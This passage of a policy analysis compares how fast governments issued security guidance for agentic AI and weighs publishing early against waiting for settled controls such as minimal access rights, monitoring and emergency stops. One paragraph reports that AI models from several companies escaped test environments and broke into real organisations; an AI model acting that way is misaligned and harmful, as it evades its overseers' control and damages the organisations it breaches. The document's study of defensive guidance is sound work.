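| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Six agencies from five countries | 1 May 2026 | Risks and remedies, for developers, vendors and operators | 7 |
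| Provisional guidance from Britain's NCSC | Agency authors | August 2026 | Managing the cyber risks of agents | 11 |
| Guidance for frontier developers | Three American agencies | October 2026 | Voluntary advice | 13 |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Open drafting | Not out by October 2026 | Detailed security controls | More than 12 |
| Supplement to Japan's security guidelines | Ministry, perhaps with the subcommittee | No sign of one by the end of October 2026 | Undecided | More than 13 |

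The starting date is somewhat arbitrary, because OWASP had already published a classification of threats to agents by then. An earlier date would add the same number of months to every row, so the gaps between rows would stay the same.

Singapore was fastest by a wide margin, but it published a draft. Its agency could attach the addendum to an existing companion guide. The six agencies published a finished text without a separate consultation in each country. CISA (2026) announced the text jointly with the others, and NSA listed CISA among the agencies "co-sealing" it, so readers cannot easily tell who wrote most of it.

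The dates are weak evidence of how fast an appointed subcommittee can work. Japan's group took about six months to produce chatbot guidance for the ministry to publish, and was apparently never reconvened. NIST has moved more slowly, partly because its overlays require more detailed work.

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that CISA, NSA and a Department of Commerce centre called CAISSI wrote the American guidance of October 2026. They were responding to a summer in which AI models from several companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations. The guidance is voluntary.

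### Waiting for stable measures or publishing early

A government has good reasons to wait. Judges may treat its advice as evidence of what a careful company does, as the Tokyo court did in 2014, and may give little weight to the word "provisional". Companies could spend money on a control that experts abandon a year later, or feel safe because they have it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* already interpreted the six agencies' text as a sign that governments expect more of companies that use agents.

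Companies do not wait for official advice before they install AI agents. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reported that critical infrastructure and defence organisations were increasingly using agents for essential work. Without official advice, a company has to rely on its own judgement or on the vendor.

The six agencies gave advice without claiming to know which defences work, and a company can follow it even if every specific defence against prompt injection changes. In a passage that the technology company TinyFish quotes, they told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. They said organisations should therefore put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. CDO Magazine reported that the agencies also recommended starting with low-risk tasks that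 involve no sensitive data.

Britain's NCSC gave similar advice a few months later. 三村 (2026) reported in *英NCSC、AIエージェントのサイバーリスク管理を提言 サンドボックス・常時監視・緊急停止を重視* that the agency's provisional guidance warns against relying only on the model's safety features. The guidance recommends isolated environments, minimal access rights, round-the-clock monitoring, separate identities for agents and an emergency stop.

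The NCSC's guidance, version 1.2 of Japan's general guidelines, the plan for the next version and the Japanese subcommittee's own advice on chatbots all include minimal access rights. This agreement suggests that the subcommittee could have recommended the measure for agents in December 2025 with little risk of having to withdraw it. It does not prove that the measure is sufficient, because officials in these countries read one another's work.

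The subcommittee had better reason to be cautious about an agent's memory, or about agents that instruct each other, because the defences are newer and a detailed rule might force companies to rebuild their systems twice. A short supplement could have covered access rights, human approval, logs and an emergency stop, and listed the unsettled subjects with a review date. Such a date would also help a company explain to a court why it had not yet adopted a measure that officials still considered experimental.

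New attacks will still appear between revisions. The consumer association NACS asked the ministry for a common format in which developers and providers could share safety information, and for a way to tell users about problems in an underlying system. With such a format, a developer that found a new attack on its model could warn every provider within days, without waiting for a ministry to convene a panel.
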